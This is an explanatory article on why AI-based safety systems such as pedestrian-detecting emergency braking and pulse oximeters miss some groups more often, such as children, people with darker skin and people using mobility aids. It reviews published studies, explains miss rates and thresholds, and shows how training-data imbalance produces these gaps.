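# Unequal protection from AI safety systems that recognize some people less reliably

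## What does it mean for a safety system to protect some people less?

A guardrail protects anyone who runs into it, but many newer safety systems must recognize a person, or measure something about their body correctly, before they can act or warn anyone. A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians must first detect the pedestrian in a camera image. A hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's blood oxygen is low must first measure that level accurately. If this step fails more often for one group of people than for another, the system protects that group less, even though its average score can still look excellent.

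Most of the evidence comes from software that detects pedestrians in street images and from pulse oximeters. A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and it can read too high on people with darker skin.

### From sensor to brake

A safety system of this kind works in four steps: sensing, recognition, decision and action. In a car with automatic emergency braking, cameras, often with radar, record the road ahead. Software searches the recording for vehicles and people. If it finds one, it calculates from distance and closing speed whether a crash is imminent. If so, the car warns the driver, and if the driver does not brake hard enough, it applies the brakes itself.

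Automatic emergency braking is already common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by auto insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 carmakers now fit it to nearly all the cars, pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, and that current systems can typically detect pedestrians. A federal standard will require it from 2029, but in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, proposed delaying the requirement until 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says current systems still have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

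A hospital monitor follows the same steps, except that a person responds at the end. The oximeter measures how much light passes through the finger, software converts the measurement into an oxygen saturation, and the monitor sounds an alarm to call a nurse if that figure falls below a limit set by staff. Suppose the limit is 90 percent and a patient's true saturation has dropped to 86. If the oximeter reads 91, the alarm stays silent and the nurse isn't called, even though the monitor compared the numbers correctly, the loudspeaker works and the nurse is nearby.

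When a safety system fails to recognize a person, the steps that depend on recognition fail too, without any warning. A car that misses a pedestrian won't automatically brake for them, even though its brakes work. The US standard, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, requires a warning light when the system detects that it cannot work properly or when someone switches it off. Missing a pedestrian doesn't turn on the light, because the system has detected no fault and its output is the same as if the road were empty.

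When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the driver may still brake in time, or the pedestrian may step back. The miss leaves the pedestrian about as safe as pedestrians were before cars had the feature, unless the driver has come to rely on it. But a wrong oximeter reading can leave a patient worse off than no reading at all, because a nurse who sees 91 on the screen has a reason not to look closer.

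### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

The *miss rate* is the share of real cases that the system fails to flag: pedestrians who were there and went undetected, patients with low oxygen and no alarm. Statisticians also call it the false negative rate. If TP is the number of people the system detects and FN the number it misses, then

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN).

The *false alarm rate* is the share of danger-free cases that the system flags anyway, as when a monitor sounds for a patient whose oxygen is fine.

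Testers need a rule for deciding whether a camera system has detected a pedestrian. The detector draws boxes around things in the image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers compare these boxes with ones that people drew by hand around the pedestrians in the test images. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) follow the usual rule. They divide the area that the two boxes share by the total area that they cover, and count the pedestrian as detected if the result is above 50 percent. The boxes don't have to match exactly, but two boxes of equal size fail the test if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

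Somebody also has to choose an *operating threshold*, the score or reading at which the system acts. A miss rate is nearly meaningless without it, because the same detector can miss many more people at a higher threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors at four thresholds on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. ALFNet, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 7 percent of them when every box it drew counted as a detection, and 61 percent when only boxes with a score of at least 0.75 counted. Between the same two thresholds, the miss rate of another detector, Cascade R-CNN, rose from 1 percent to 11 percent.

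A very low threshold would miss almost nobody, but the low-scoring boxes also include posts and shadows, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow may get hit from behind. When NHTSA wrote its standard, several carmakers objected that the high-speed tests, in which the car must not touch a vehicle ahead, would force earlier braking and so cause false activations. Honda told the regulator that its systems would have to brake on much less reliable recognition. NHTSA kept the requirement, but with the proposed delay it is again asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. Any threshold that a carmaker can accept will still miss some people, which leaves open the question of who they will be.

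The *miss-rate gap* measures that difference. It is one group's miss rate minus a reference group's, in percentage points. A positive gap means that the system misses the first group more often. The gap also changes with the threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared people whose legs were straight and close together, which usually means they were standing still, with people in a walking posture. For a detector called F2DNet, the gap was 2.9 points at a threshold of 0.25 and 10.8 points at 0.75. An engineer who raises the threshold to prevent false braking can therefore widen a gap between groups without intending to.

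False alarms in pedestrian detection can't be divided by group the way misses can. When a detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, there is no person with an age or skin tone to record, so the pedestrian studies compare groups only on misses. False low-oxygen alarms can be compared across groups because each one involves a patient.

Gaps in protection may come from the *training distribution*, the mix of people and conditions in the data engineers used to build or calibrate a system, such as labeled street images for a detector or volunteers' readings for an oximeter. Khoshkdahan and colleagues give the example of a detector trained mostly on people facing the camera, which might be less reliable at detecting people in profile, who are often crossing the road. A group that is rare in the training data is often rare in the test data too, so errors on that group have little effect on the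 overall accuracy that is usually reported.

### How an average hides a group

The usual way is *pooled accuracy*, one figure for everyone in the test. An invented example shows the trouble. Group A makes up 97 percent of a car's encounters with pedestrians, and the system misses 5 percent of them. Group B makes up 3 percent, and the system misses 40 percent. The pooled miss rate weights each group by its share:

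0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 40% = 6.05%.

That figure is close to group A's miss rate and far from group B's. In 10,000 encounters the system misses 605 people, and 120 of them, about a fifth, come from group B, which makes up 3 percent of the total. If the system instead missed 80 percent of group B, the pooled rate would rise from 6.05 to 7.25 percent.

| Invented scenario | Miss rate, group A | Miss rate, group B | Pooled miss rate |
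|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 40% | 6.05% |
| B's miss rate doubles | 5% | 80% | 7.25% |
| A's miss rate rises a little, B's stays put | 6.24% | 40% | 7.25% |
| A's miss rate falls while B's doubles | 3% | 80% | 5.31% |

Anyone who sees only the last column cannot tell the second scenario from the third, although a group has lost most of its protection in one and everyone's protection is about the same as before in the other. The bottom row is more misleading, because the pooled figure improves after a software update that helps the large group a little but sharply reduces the small group's protection. A team that relied on the pooled figure would release that update.

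The 3 percent figure is plausible. Li and colleagues labeled the age of 20,115 pedestrians in four sets of street images. Of these, 591, just under 3 percent, were children, whom detectors miss much more often than adults.

The miss rates in such studies come from single images, but a car's camera takes many frames a second. If the software misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds them in the next, the miss adds very little danger. Misses are more dangerous when they continue from frame to frame because their cause, such as darkness or the pedestrian's small size, is still present.

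### How this differs from an unfair loan decision

Much of the argument about unfair algorithms concerns *allocative harm*, in which a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group, for instance in lending, hiring or housing. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), which sorted the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks, distinguishes this from *quality-of-service harm*, in which a system works worse for some groups. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) makes the same distinction and lists alienation, extra effort and loss of the system's benefit as effects of worse service.

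Failing to detect a pedestrian is by definition a quality-of-service harm, but it fits the category poorly because the pedestrian isn't using the system. As Shelby and colleagues note, researchers usually picture this harm as happening to someone who uses the system directly, such as a speaker whose accent the speech recognition can't handle. That speaker notices the failure and can repeat the sentence or type instead.

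When a bank's software refuses someone a loan, it makes a decision about that person's application. The applicant knows about the refusal and can complain, and the bank has a file that an auditor can later compare with others. When a detector misses a pedestrian, no one has made a decision against that person. Engineers did choose the threshold and the training images, but they chose them for everyone at once.

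The pedestrian also didn't choose the car. Someone else compared the safety ratings and bought it. Because automatic braking for pedestrians protects people outside the vehicle, NHTSA doubted that it would spread through the market as fast as automatic braking for other cars had, and gave this as one reason to require it by law. Patients are in a similar position, since the hospital buys the oximeter.

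Most misses also leave no record. The driver usually brakes in time, and the car logs no missed pedestrian because its software never registered one. When a hospital monitor misses a problem, it stores a normal reading. After a serious crash, however, investigators may reconstruct what the software had detected. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), Brandao cites the crash of an Uber test vehicle whose software had detected a pedestrian only with low confidence, and warns that if such weak detections are more likely for certain kinds of people, crashes will be too. But a single crash can't show whether a system misses people in one group more often than people in another.

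People can find a safety system's misses when they have a second, independent measurement of the truth, such as hand-drawn boxes in street images or airflow in a sleep clinic. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study of sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Scoring by oxygen level identified roughly 20 percent fewer of the breathing events found by airflow in Black participants than in white participants. Oxygen readings alone would not have revealed this gap. The oximeter may have read too high, or oxygen may really have fallen less in some participants, and airflow alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

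### Which groups the evidence covers

Researchers have looked mainly at skin tone, age and sex. In their study of pedestrian detection, Li and colleagues chose these attributes because a person can judge them from a street photograph and because fairness research studies them most. Their annotators labeled people as male or female and as child or adult by appearance. The skin tone labels came with one of the image sets and had only two values, light and dark. The oximeter evidence is mostly about skin tone and race.

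There is little evidence on disability. *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019), a review of how pedestrians and self-driving cars respond to each other, found that much, if not all, of the research assumed a fully able-bodied pedestrian. It warned that models based on that assumption could fail to predict how someone in a wheelchair crosses a street. The review identified missing research but did not measure a gap in protection. The newer detection studies by Li and colleagues and by Khoshkdahan and colleagues could not measure one either, because neither labeled disability.

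Their measurements also don't clearly show whether detectors find wheelchair users less reliably. In the European images, detectors did worst when something hid a person's hips, knees or ankles, so they may miss people whose legs are partly behind a wheel or an armrest. But the same detectors found people with bent knees more easily than people with straight legs, which suggests wheelchair users might be easier to detect. Only a test with wheelchair users in the images would settle the question.

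## Do pedestrian detectors miss some people more often?

Strong evidence shows that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. The evidence on skin tone is unsettled. In 2023, news reports repeated a finding that detectors miss dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often, but that gap nearly vanished when the researchers revised their paper. Detectors also miss women slightly more often than men at night, mostly in one set of images. Researchers have also tested detectors on people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, but those tests didn't measure how often the detectors missed them.

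All the results below come from research software running on stored images. Cars on sale may also use radar, frame-to-frame tracking and their makers' own training data, so their miss rates will differ.

### Children and adults

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandao compared 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs of people in streets and other urban places. Brandao didn't have to run the methods, because a public ranking, the Caltech Pedestrian Detection Benchmark, had already published the boxes that each one drew on the photographs. Brandao labeled 589 people in the photographs as child or adult and as male or female, then recalculated every method's miss rate for each group.

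Children had the higher miss rate with 27 of the 33 methods, and with all 24 of the best ones, those that missed fewer than 30 percent of people. The gap averaged 4 points over all the methods and 7 points over the best 24. (The paper prints these as 0.04 and 0.07 "percentage points", but they are fractions.)

The agreement among the 24 methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all processed the same children. About 41 of the 589 people (7 percent) were children, so each child counts for 2.4 points and a 7-point gap amounts to roughly three children. If a few of them were bending down or standing in an awkward spot, most of the methods would have had trouble with them. Brandao's significance test (p = 0.043) compared methods with one another, so it can't rule this out. Brandao was also the only annotator, and lists this as a limitation of the study, along with the fact that the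 photographs don't show driving situations.

Li and colleagues provided stronger evidence for the finding in a study that circulated as *Unveiling the Blind Spots* before a journal published it in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four sets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, which comes from American roads. Two annotators independently judged the age and sex of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The annotators' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8 on every set (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance).

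Li and colleagues compared miss rates for 19,524 adults and 591 children. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate was 43.89 percent for children and 23.75 percent for adults. All eight detectors missed children more often. When the two groups were compared separately for each detector on each image set, the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 comparisons.

A gap this large isn't an accident of which children were in the pictures. For a miss rate *p* measured on *n* people, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

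margin = ±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For 591 children and a miss rate of 43.89 percent, that comes to about 4 points either way.

The eight detectors behind this average performed very differently. The four general object detectors, which also detect cars and traffic lights, missed 5 to 14 percent of the adults and 26 to 44 percent of the children. The four designed for pedestrians missed 34 to 45 percent of the adults and 47 to 61 percent of the children. The gap between adults and children was wider for the better detectors. Faster R-CNN, a general detector, missed 5.24 percent of adults and 26.06 percent of children, so a child was about five times as likely to go undetected. CSP, a pedestrian detector, missed 37.74 percent of adults and 50.42 percent of children.

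A wide gap between the miss rates for children and adults is a poor reason to reject a detector. Faster R-CNN misses far fewer children than CSP, although its gap is 8 points wider. Brandao found the same pattern in the INRIA photographs, where the best method missed children at nearly twice the adult rate but still detected more children than the second-best method. Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to children's small size in the image.

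Li and colleagues also separated day from night. The table gives the average miss rates of the eight detectors.

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin (BDD100K only) | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin (BDD100K only) | 27.16% | 44.01% |

At night the detectors missed nearly two-thirds of the children. The EuroCity night set has only 68 labeled children, and the published percentages imply that BDD100K adds three more, so the margin of error is about 11 points. The miss rate is still clearly high, but the data can't show that the gap between children and adults grows after dark, because it rises only from 22.45 to 25.48 points.

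Both of those gaps are larger than the overall gap of 20.14 points because about 26 percent of the labeled adults appear in night images, compared with 12 percent of the children. Night images are harder, so they raise the adults' overall miss rate more than the children's, which narrows the overall gap.

Rain raised the adults' miss rate from 17.92 to 29.05 percent but left the gap between adults and children almost unchanged, at a little over 21 points. The rainy images appear to include only about 20 children, though, so a fairly large change in the gap could have gone unnoticed.

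### Women at night

In daylight, the detectors missed men and women equally often. At night, their miss rate was on average 3.37 percentage points higher for women than for men. All eight detectors missed women more often at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them.

The gap between women and men varied widely across detectors. ALFNet's miss rate was 6.14 percentage points higher for women, while the gap was 0.76 points for Cascade R-CNN and 1.66 for Faster R-CNN, the two detectors with the lowest miss rates. Most of the people labeled in nighttime images come from EuroCity Persons, so the result depends heavily on how one project photographed its streets.

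Nobody has shown why the gap appears. Li and colleagues found that it also grows as image contrast falls, which is consistent with it appearing after dark. Women are shorter than men on average, so part of the gap may come from the same size effect that makes children hard to detect. If so, some of the gap should remain in daylight.

Over all hours, the gap between women and men was 1.19 points and not significant. In Brandao's results, women had the higher miss rate with 24 of 33 methods, by about one point on average, but that difference was not significant either.

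### Skin tone in the 2019 study

The skin tone debate began with *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019). They sorted people in the BDD100K dataset into a lighter group (Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3) and a darker group (types 4 to 6). Dermatologists devised the Fitzpatrick scale to predict how easily skin burns in the sun.

The researchers kept only people whose box covered at least 10,000 pixels, for instance 50 pixels wide and 200 tall. They had planned to label everyone in the images, but many of the cropped pictures were tiny, and the same annotator would give the same person different labels on different occasions. For the training images, three paid online workers labeled each person, and a label counted if two of them agreed. This gave 2,724 people labeled lighter-skinned and 789 labeled darker-skinned. The researchers themselves labeled the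 smaller validation set, which BDD100K sets aside for testing. It had 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

They didn't report miss rates. Their measure was *average precision*, which covers all confidence thresholds at once. At any threshold, a detector has a recall, the share of people it finds (100 percent minus the miss rate), and a precision, the share of its boxes that really contain a person. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. If *p*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*, then

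average precision = ∫ *p*(*r*) d*r*, with *r* running from 0 to 1.

A perfect detector scores 100 percent. Wilson and colleagues, Brandao, and Li and colleagues all reported scores under the usual 50 percent overlap rule, but Wilson and colleagues emphasized a stricter rule that requires 75 percent. Under the stricter rule, a box of the right size fails if it is more than one-seventh of its width too far to the side, compared with one-third under the usual rule.

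They tested eight versions of two general detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The averages are below. A positive gap means a worse score for darker-skinned people.

| People tested | Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| Validation set | 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
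| Training set | 50% | 90.7 | 93.2 | −2.5 |
| Training set | 75% | 62.0 | 62.2 | −0.2 |
| Training set, unobstructed people only | 50% | 94.6 | 95.1 | −0.5 |
| Training set, unobstructed people only | 75% | 68.6 | 65.1 | 3.5 |

The paper's main result is the 11.2-point gap in the second row. In the same images, the gap was only 0.6 points under the looser rule. The detectors found darker-skinned people about as well as lighter-skinned people but placed the boxes around them less accurately. Misplacing a box is a different failure from missing a person, but it could still matter in a car, because the car's software must locate people and determine whether they are in its path.

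There were also only 100 darker-skinned people in the validation set. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on so few people could be off by 17 points, and the score for lighter-skinned people by 8. They estimated that confirming a true gap of 5 points would require about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They knew of no academic driving dataset with that many. They also trained a Faster R-CNN on BDD100K itself ten times and found an average gap of 6.3 points under the strict rule. This shows that the gap wasn't a fluke of one training run, but all ten versions were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people.

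The training set offered Wilson and colleagues a better test of the COCO-trained models, which had never processed its images. It contained nearly eight times as many darker-skinned people as the validation set. The gap disappeared there. In the appendix, they write that either the validation result was a sampling error or the two sets of images differed in some important way. When they removed people who were partly hidden, a gap of 3.5 points returned under the strict rule but not under the looser one. They write in the main text that the pattern persists on the training set, but this is true only after that removal.

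Later papers have cited the study for more than it found. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite it as showing that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often and are 2.8 percent less precise for them in low light. The 2.8-point gap is actually across all hours, for the detector trained on BDD100K. At night, that detector scored higher on darker-skinned people (50.8) than on lighter-skinned people (43.3), but this means little because the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

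### The figure that changed

The first version of the study by Li and colleagues, from 2023, reported that detectors' miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones, and concluded that poor light widened the gap. The press covered this version. Later versions report that detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often, by an average of 0.44 percentage points, but this difference is not statistically significant.

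The original and revised results for individual detectors show where the 7.52 points came from. Both sets include miss rates for dry weather.

| Detector | First version: light | First version: dark | Revised: light | Revised: dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% | 33.68% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77% | 33.16% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.74% | 2.95% | 4.59% | 2.60% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04% | 2.78% | 3.93% | 2.60% |
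| ALFNet | 34.66% | 36.98% | 34.90% | 36.92% |
| CSP | 52.90% | 57.12% | 53.05% | 57.02% |
| MGAN | 44.48% | 47.92% | 44.68% | 47.83% |
| PRNet | 51.59% | 52.95% | 51.99% | 52.86% |
| Average | 26.08% | 33.44% | 25.49% | 25.89% |

Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for 6.4 of the 7.36 percentage points between the average miss rates for dark-skinned and light-skinned people in the first version. In the revision, their miss rates for dark-skinned people fell from about 33 percent to under 4 percent, while the other six detectors' results hardly changed.

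The revised results section gives no reason for the change. The two detectors' results for other groups changed as well. For example, YOLOX's miss rate for adults in dry weather fell from 28.30 percent to 10.45 percent. This suggests that the team reran these detectors, perhaps with a different version of the software or after fixing a processing mistake. The child gap in dry weather barely changed, from 21.95 percentage points to 21.28.

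*Unveiling the Blind Spots* still lists significant bias "across different age and skin tone groups" as a finding in its introduction, although the revised data no longer support the claim about skin tone. Two sentences later, it reports that skin tone makes little difference, but a reader who stops at the first sentence will miss this.

In the revised results, the four general detectors missed light-skinned people 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points more often than dark-skinned people. The difference was statistically significant for RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. Three of the four pedestrian detectors, ALFNet, CSP and MGAN, missed dark-skinned people 1.4 to 3.4 points more often. These pedestrian detectors missed between 43 and 65 percent of both groups, although everyone in the sample appeared large in the image. A carmaker could hardly use a detector with that miss rate, so the general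 detectors are the better guide.

The results also didn't support the idea that poor light makes detection worse for dark-skinned pedestrians. At night, the average miss rate was 3.16 percentage points higher for light-skinned people. Lower contrast had no consistent effect across detectors. CSP and PRNet had more difficulty with dark-skinned people as contrast fell, while RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had more difficulty with light-skinned people.

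### Do the two skin tone studies disagree?

The studies by Wilson and colleagues and by Li and colleagues largely agree when compared like for like, although the first is widely cited for a skin tone gap and the newer one reports almost none. Li and colleagues used existing skin tone labels for BDD100K, which covered 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people, exactly the numbers in Wilson's training set. On that set, with the 50 percent overlap rule that Li and colleagues also used, Wilson's detectors scored 2.5 points better on darker-skinned people. The general detectors that Li and colleagues ran also did slightly better on them.

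The 11.2-point gap comes from a different, much smaller group of people and a stricter rule for box placement. The 3.5-point gap among unobstructed people in the training set is the best remaining evidence that skin tone affects how accurately detectors place their boxes. The measurement is worth repeating on new images.

Neither study rules out an effect of skin tone on the road. Both depend on one set of American images, with labels that divide all skin tones into two groups. Because annotators couldn't judge skin tone in small pictures, the labels cover only people who appear large, most of whom are close to the car. The labels therefore leave out the distant, dimly lit people whom detectors have the most trouble detecting. Judging by the published percentages, Li and colleagues had only 119 dark-skinned people at night. Both studies could miss an effect limited to distant pedestrians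 on dark streets.

### Posture, hidden legs and newer detectors

The detectors in these three studies date from 2021 or earlier, and most of Brandao's methods are from an older generation, so their exact miss rates are now mainly of historical interest. Khoshkdahan and colleagues (2025) tested the newest software of any fairness study, including three versions of YOLOv12, a general detector released that year. Two versions had only general training, and the researchers trained the third further on pedestrian images.

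Khoshkdahan and colleagues classified pedestrians by body position rather than by age, sex or skin tone. Annotators had marked 17 points on each person's body, such as the hips, knees and ankles. Software used the angles between these points to determine whether the person's legs were together and their elbows straight, and a separate label recorded which way they faced. This automatic sorting let the researchers include far more people than anyone could label by hand for age.

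At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.47 percent of people on average. They missed people standing with straight legs close together 6.8 percentage points more often than others, and people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. The side-view gap may be the most serious, because many of these people are crossing the road.

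Hidden body parts made a larger difference. When something covered a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 points for an eye, ear or the nose. Detectors are therefore particularly likely to miss a person standing behind a parked car with only their head and chest visible. The same car may hide a small child completely, in which case no camera-based detector can detect the child.

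Small or distant figures don't explain the posture gaps. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only people more than 110 pixels tall, every gap stayed in the same direction, and on average none changed by more than about 1.5 points.

Cascade R-CNN, a design from 2018, had the lowest miss rates and the smallest gaps, even though some of the other detectors were newer. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed people with their legs together 2.1 percentage points more often than other pedestrians, while the larger general version of YOLOv12 missed them 14.8 points more often. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Cascade R-CNN had extra training on pedestrian images and this version of YOLOv12 had none.

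Khoshkdahan and colleagues concluded that detectors with lower miss rates generally have smaller gaps between groups. That held for posture, but Li and colleagues found the opposite for age, where the detectors that missed the fewest people had the widest gaps. A carmaker therefore can't assume that the detector with the best overall score will also have smaller gaps.

### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

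Wheelchair users are difficult to study with existing driving images because the labels don't identify them. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) reviewed widely used datasets, including KITTI, Waymo and Cityscapes, in *PMMA* and found that their pedestrian labels don't record whether someone uses a mobility aid.

Liu and colleagues made a set of about 28,000 images. They mounted a camera on a four-meter pole in a Montreal parking lot and filmed volunteers with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. They trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories, including ordinary pedestrians, cane users, people in wheelchairs and people pushing someone in a wheelchair.

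The detectors recognized wheelchair users best. Under the 50 percent overlap rule, YOLOX, one of the strongest detectors, had an average precision of 88.9 percent for people wheeling themselves, 66.2 percent for pedestrians without an aid and 16.2 percent for cane users. No detector scored above 27 percent on cane users.

The detectors often classified people with canes as ordinary pedestrians because a cane is thin and easy to overlook. The test counts that as an error, but a car would still brake for the person, so these scores don't show that the detectors missed people with canes. The wheelchair score isn't a miss rate either. The detectors had trained on many images of the same few wheelchairs, filmed in the same parking lot on the same day, whereas a detector trained on ordinary street images may have had very few examples of wheelchairs. The volunteers were graduate students acting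 out scenes, and none used a mobility aid in daily life.

The images are public, so someone could run an ordinary pedestrian detector on them and count the wheelchair users it misses. That would give a first estimate of the miss rate, although the high camera has a different view from a car's.

Some researchers have studied other sensors, mainly to locate people with mobility aids. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) is about using thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, at crossings with traffic lights. It notes that an established set of over 17,000 images of people with mobility aids covers only indoor places such as hospitals.

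*DROW* (2016) describes a detector that finds wheelchairs and walkers with a laser scanner, which measures distance instead of recording a picture. The detector did well on wheelchairs and worse on walkers, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers ignored which of the two aids it had named. Like the camera detectors in Montreal, it often found the person but named the wrong aid.

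Detectors that use lidar, the laser sensor on many self-driving cars, could still miss some people more often than others. Brandao warned in 2019 that unbalanced training data can affect lidar as well as cameras. A child also returns fewer laser points than an adult at the same distance, just as a child fills fewer pixels in a photograph. Measuring a lidar detector's miss rate for children would require age labels on the people in lidar recordings, like those Li and colleagues added to street images.

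## How do gaps in training data turn into missed people, and what closes them?

Training adjusts a detector to minimize its average error on the training images. A group that makes up 3 percent of those images barely affects the average, so the detector can do badly on that group and still have a low average error. Underrepresentation is the usual explanation for unequal miss rates, but it accounts for only some of them. Detectors also have trouble with groups that are common in the data, and children are rare as well as small in the image. Adding images of the missed group helps only in some cases.

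### Why a small group counts for little

During training, software compares the detector's output for each image with the labels that people made and computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the output gets worse. It then changes the detector's internal settings, its parameters, to bring the average loss down. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the average as a sum over groups, each weighted by its share. For a group A with 97 percent of the people and a group B with 3 percent, that gives

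average loss = 0.97 × (loss on A) + 0.03 × (loss on B).

One point of loss on group A counts as much as 32 points on group B in the average. A change that raises the detector's loss by 30 points on B and lowers it by one point on A reduces the average loss, so training will keep it.

This does harm only when the detector can't do well on both groups at once. Imagine a very crude detector with a single parameter, the height *h* of the human figure it looks for. The adults in the training images are all 170 cm tall, the children are all 110 cm, and the loss is the squared difference between *h* and the person's height. If 3 percent of the people are children,

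average loss = 0.97 × (*h* − 170)² + 0.03 × (*h* − 110)².

The average is lowest where its derivative is zero:

0.97 × (*h* − 170) + 0.03 × (*h* − 110) = 0, so *h* = 0.97 × 170 + 0.03 × 110 = 168.2 cm.

The best compromise is simply the average height in the training data, which is nearly the adults' height. Changing the mix moves it.

| Children in training data | Best *h* | Off by, for adults | Off by, for children |
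|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 168.2 cm | 1.8 cm | 58.2 cm |
| 20% | 158 cm | 12 cm | 48 cm |
| 50% | 140 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |

Moving a single template a centimeter closer to the children's height moves it a centimeter further from the adults'. A detector with two templates could set one to 170 and the other to 110 and fit everyone perfectly, whatever the proportion of adults to children. Real detectors have millions of parameters, so they are closer to the two-template case, and a forced compromise is less likely to be their main problem. But a detector still needs examples to learn the second template, and with only a handful of children it may learn a poor one.

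### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these problems. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample of data, and taking a majority vote of all the resulting models for each person. A group's error then splits into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make from the same input. Bias (in the statistical sense, not prejudice) is the error of the models' majority vote compared with that best model. Variance is the extra error caused by individual models differing from the majority vote.

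| Part | Example with pedestrians | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A figure too dark or too small for anyone to recognize | A better camera or another sensor |
| Bias | The single template, which can't fit both heights | A more flexible model |
| Variance | A detector that had only 40 children to learn from | More training examples |

(For yes-or-no errors the exact formula has a twist: where the majority vote is wrong, straying from it lowers the error, so variance counts as negative there.)

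The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Chen and colleagues prove that if the groups differ in noise, no model can equalize their errors without new information or added bias or variance. In practice, adding bias or variance often means making the model worse for the group it had served better.

A model that used census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000 a year missed 44.8 percent of the women who did and 38.8 percent of the men who did. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in miss rates by 40 percent. But curves fitted to the results suggest that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited records of the same kind, so a shortage of records explains only part of it.

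A group's size alone doesn't predict a model's error for that group. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from the notes on 25,879 intensive care patients. White patients made up 70.8 percent of the total, but the model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 percent.

A development team can estimate variance by retraining on random subsets of its data. Noise and bias are much harder to tell apart for data as complex as images. But noise is the same for every model that works from the same input, so if two detectors differ greatly on the same pictures, noise can't be the reason.

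### How fast the error falls with more data

Rolf and colleagues turn the effect of data into a formula. If *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training examples from group *g* and *n* is the number from all groups together, then roughly

error on group *g* = σ² × *n*<sub>g</sub><sup>−p</sup> + τ² × *n*<sup>−q</sup> + δ.

The σ² term covers what the model can learn only from the group itself. The τ² term covers what it can learn from anyone, such as the general outline of a person. The constant δ is the error that remains no matter how much data the team collects. Depending on which term is largest, the team should collect more data from the missed group, collect more from everyone, or stop collecting and look for a different remedy.

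The exponent *p* determines how many more examples from a group are needed to shrink its σ² term. In an easy photo-sorting task, Rolf and colleagues found values near 0.5, so halving the term takes four times as many examples. For photographs of skin lesions from patients aged 55 and over, *p* was about 0.2, so halving the term would take 32 times as many. Rolf and colleagues caution that such estimates are unstable because quite different values can fit the same results.

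The formula also gives the best mix for a developer who cares only about the average. If the groups are equally hard to learn, the best share of the training data for each group is proportional to

(its share of the population)<sup>1/(p+1)</sup>.

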